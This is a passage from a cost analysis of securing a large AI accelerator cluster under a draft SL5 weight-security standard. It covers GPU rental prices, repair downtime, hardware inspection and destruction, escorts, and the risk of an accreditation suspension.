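The value of an accelerator-hour depends heavily on the accelerator model. Three dollars is still about right for an H100. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

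Newer accelerators cost about three times as much to rent. On November 28 the implied rental price was $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rental company Nebius raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 on October 1, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed a lower price of $6.22 for the GB200, the version sold in racks of 72.

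| Yearly cost | First assumptions | Revised values |
|---|---|---|
| Extra repair labor | $5.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Idle time, if each repair stops 1 accelerator | $0.65 million | $0.69 million |
| Idle time, if each repair stops 72 | $46.7 million | $49.4 million |
| Inspecting 1% of new accelerators | $4 million | $2 million |
| Inspecting all of them | $400 million | $200 million |

The idle-time figures hardly change because the lower repair rate and the higher rental price almost cancel out. In both columns, labor matters much less than how many accelerators stop during a repair and how many new ones the company inspects.

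### How much delay costs

The next table uses the revised values and varies the extra wait.

| Extra wait per repair | 1 accelerator stops | 4 stop (a tray) | 72 stop (a rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $0.06 million | $0.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 24 hours | $0.7 million | $2.7 million | $49 million |
| 1 week | $4.8 million | $19 million | $345 million |
| 64 days | $44 million | $175 million | $3.2 billion |

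The last row uses 64 days, the average time to authorize a contractor's classified system, though routine repairs don't have to wait for this authorization. If every repair stopped a rack for 64 days, more than a third of the cluster would be idle at any time.

The shielded racks in the SL5 draft complicate this. A failed tray may wait a day for its replacement while the rest of the rack keeps working. When the technician opens the shield, however, the company may have to stop all protected work in that rack. Suppose 4 accelerators are idle for 24 hours and the other 68 for 2 hours. The yearly cost is then

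3,000 × (4 × 24 + 68 × 2) × $9.52 ≈ $6.6 million.

More than half of that comes from the two hours with the door open.

All these figures apply only if the company could have sold or fully used the lost hours. If it has accelerators to spare, an idle hour costs it much less. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000, lasts five years and uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, based on a rack of 72 drawing 120 kilowatts at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owning and running it then costs about 80 cents an hour, and the $6.6 million falls to less than $0.6 million. The rental price is the better measure for a company short of computing power, as the leading AI labs usually are.

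### Inspection, destruction and lost warranties

An inspection budget of $10,000 per accelerator would buy about 67 hours of work at $150 an hour, enough for a thorough laboratory examination. It is also a third of the assumed purchase price, so inspecting every accelerator adds a third to the hardware bill however often the company buys. If the company replaced its accelerators every 2.5 years, it would spend $1.2 billion a year on hardware and $400 million a year on inspections. Replacing them every eight years would reduce those amounts to $375 million and $125 million.

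Inspecting whole trays would be cheaper. If a tray holds four accelerators and one $10,000 inspection covers all of them, a full inspection costs $50 million a year with a five-year refresh, a quarter of the earlier figure. A company with its own X-ray equipment might need only four hours of labor per tray. That would cut the cost to $3 million plus the equipment, but a quick scan could miss the subtle changes that a capable spy would make.

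The formula counts inspections of new generations of hardware but leaves out several other costs, such as inspecting replacement parts. Inspecting 3,000 replacement parts a year at $10,000 each would add $30 million.

The estimate also leaves out repeat inspections of hardware already in use. The SL5 draft calls for these "periodically" and lets companies choose the interval, which may be the most expensive decision it leaves to them. Inspecting each of the 25,000 trays once a year would cost $250 million, more than any other item here except a full inspection of single accelerators at the fastest refresh rate.

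If the company has to destroy failed accelerators instead of returning them under warranty, it may have to pay for the replacements. Replacing 3,000 accelerators a year at $30,000 each would cost $90 million. This is a high estimate, because warranties run out and the real number of replacements may be much lower. At a replacement rate of 0.3% a year, the bottom of the likely range, the cost would be $9 million.

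Destroying retired hardware also means giving up some resale value. If the company replaced 20,000 accelerators a year and could have sold each for $3,000, it would lose another $60 million a year. Destroying failed drives would cost far less. About 10 drives a week might fail in a cluster this size, which at $1,000 each comes to about $0.5 million a year.

### Comparison with the cost of running the cluster

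With a five-year refresh, the accelerators cost $600 million a year and their electricity about $100 million. The next table compares the costs of two ways of running the cluster with that total of about $700 million. In the lean version, the company inspects 1% of new trays and replacement parts, and it can clean old hardware well enough to return or sell it. In the strict version, it inspects every new tray and replacement part once and destroys the hardware it removes.

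| Yearly cost | Lean | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Extra repair labor | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Idle time | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| Inspections | $0.8 million | $80 million |
| Lost warranty value | None | $90 million |
| Lost resale value | None | $60 million |
| Total | About $14 million | About $243 million |
| Share of $700 million | 2% | 35% |

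The percentages are somewhat too high, because the $700 million leaves out networks, buildings, cooling and ordinary staff. They would also be much lower if measured against market prices. Renting 100,000 accelerators for a year at $9.52 an hour each would cost $8.3 billion, and even the strict version would add only about 3% to that.

A cluster in a SCIF would probably fall between the two. The SCIF rules require escorts and control of storage media but don't require an X-ray of every tray. A company that wanted to resist the attackers SL5 is meant to stop would be closer to the strict version. Almost all the extra money would go to guarding against altered hardware and leftover data, and very little to keeping the room's approval up to date.

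### Ways to reduce the cost

At 3,000 repairs a year, the cluster would need about eight a day. Four extra hours for each repair adds up to 12,000 hours a year, or about seven people's work. At the 9,000 repairs first assumed, the extra work would take 20 people. Under the SL5 draft, technicians with full access and the highest level of vetting would still need a second authorized person, but no escorts. Doing without escorts could halve the extra labor and save about $0.9 million a year. Investigating ten technicians would cost only about $59,000 at DCSA's prices. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center already tells SCIFs to use cleared maintenance staff as far as possible.

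Keeping two such technicians on duty around the clock would take 17,520 hours of work a year, or about ten people once holidays and training are counted. An ordinary cluster of this size also needs repair staff, so most of the technicians' pay wouldn't be an extra cost.

Saving up repairs for a weekly visit reduces escort duty, but with new hardware it may cost more than it saves. A failed tray would wait 84 hours on average instead of 24. At the B200's rental price, the extra idle time would cost about $6.9 million a year, several times the total labor bill of $1.8 million. With H100s the extra cost would be about $2 million, so the company would roughly break even at best. Weekly visits make more sense if the idle hours have little value or if fewer visits make the room noticeably safer.

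**Spare parts.** A stock of inspected spares shortens the wait, but each spare tray holds four idle accelerators. Two weeks' supply would be about 115 trays, containing $13.8 million of accelerators. Pumps and power supplies are cheap, and a missing one can stop a whole rack of B200s, which loses the company about $685 an hour. The company should therefore keep plenty of these parts and fewer trays.

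**Shared facilities.** Smaller companies can avoid some of the fixed costs by renting space in a facility that is already accredited. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) recommends this for companies entering classified work because it spares them the initial investment and the upkeep. Plante Moran gives no prices, but if ten companies with 1,000 accelerators each shared one site, guards would cost each company about $130,000 a year instead of $1.3 million.

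Sharing a facility adds paperwork. When one intelligence agency's program moves into another's SCIF, the newcomer has to start a co-use agreement, and computer security officials have to take part if it brings its own machines. An agency is required to accept another's accredited room only if the room has no waivers. AI companies would also want to keep their weights from each other, so they could share the guards, the outer building and an inspection laboratory more easily than the racks. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, sharing would save too little to be worth the trouble.

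### The cost of a suspended accreditation

If an official suspended the whole room's accreditation, 100,000 accelerators would stop, at a cost of about $23 million a day at the B200's rental price. If regaining the accreditation took two months, which is Adamo Security's average, the loss would be about $1.4 billion, although that average comes mostly from rooms between contracts. If the company could fix the problem in five days, the loss would be about $114 million.

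These losses apply to a company that needs every accelerator. A company with spare capacity elsewhere would lose about $2 million a day in hardware and electricity costs, or $115 million over two months. Neither figure includes penalties or lost customers.

The chance of a suspension is harder to estimate. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared contractor facilities and recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, according to *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of an April 2026 report by Congress's auditors. That is six to seven violations per 100 facilities, and companies presumably correct most of them without closing a room.

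If the yearly chance of a two-month suspension is between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the average cost is between $1.4 million and $14 million a year. The upper figure is as large as all the lean version's other costs combined, so a company that cut its security staff to save $1 million could easily lose money overall.

Splitting the cluster between two separately accredited rooms would halve the largest possible loss. The average loss would stay the same if each room were as likely to be suspended as the single room was. The company would also have to pay for two sets of guards.

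A full-size standby room would cost about $700 million a year for hardware and electricity, far more than the risk justifies. A small accredited room with enough accelerators to store the weights and run the most urgent services would be much easier to justify. With 1,000 accelerators, it would cost about $7 million a year, plus the cost of guards if it couldn't share another site's.
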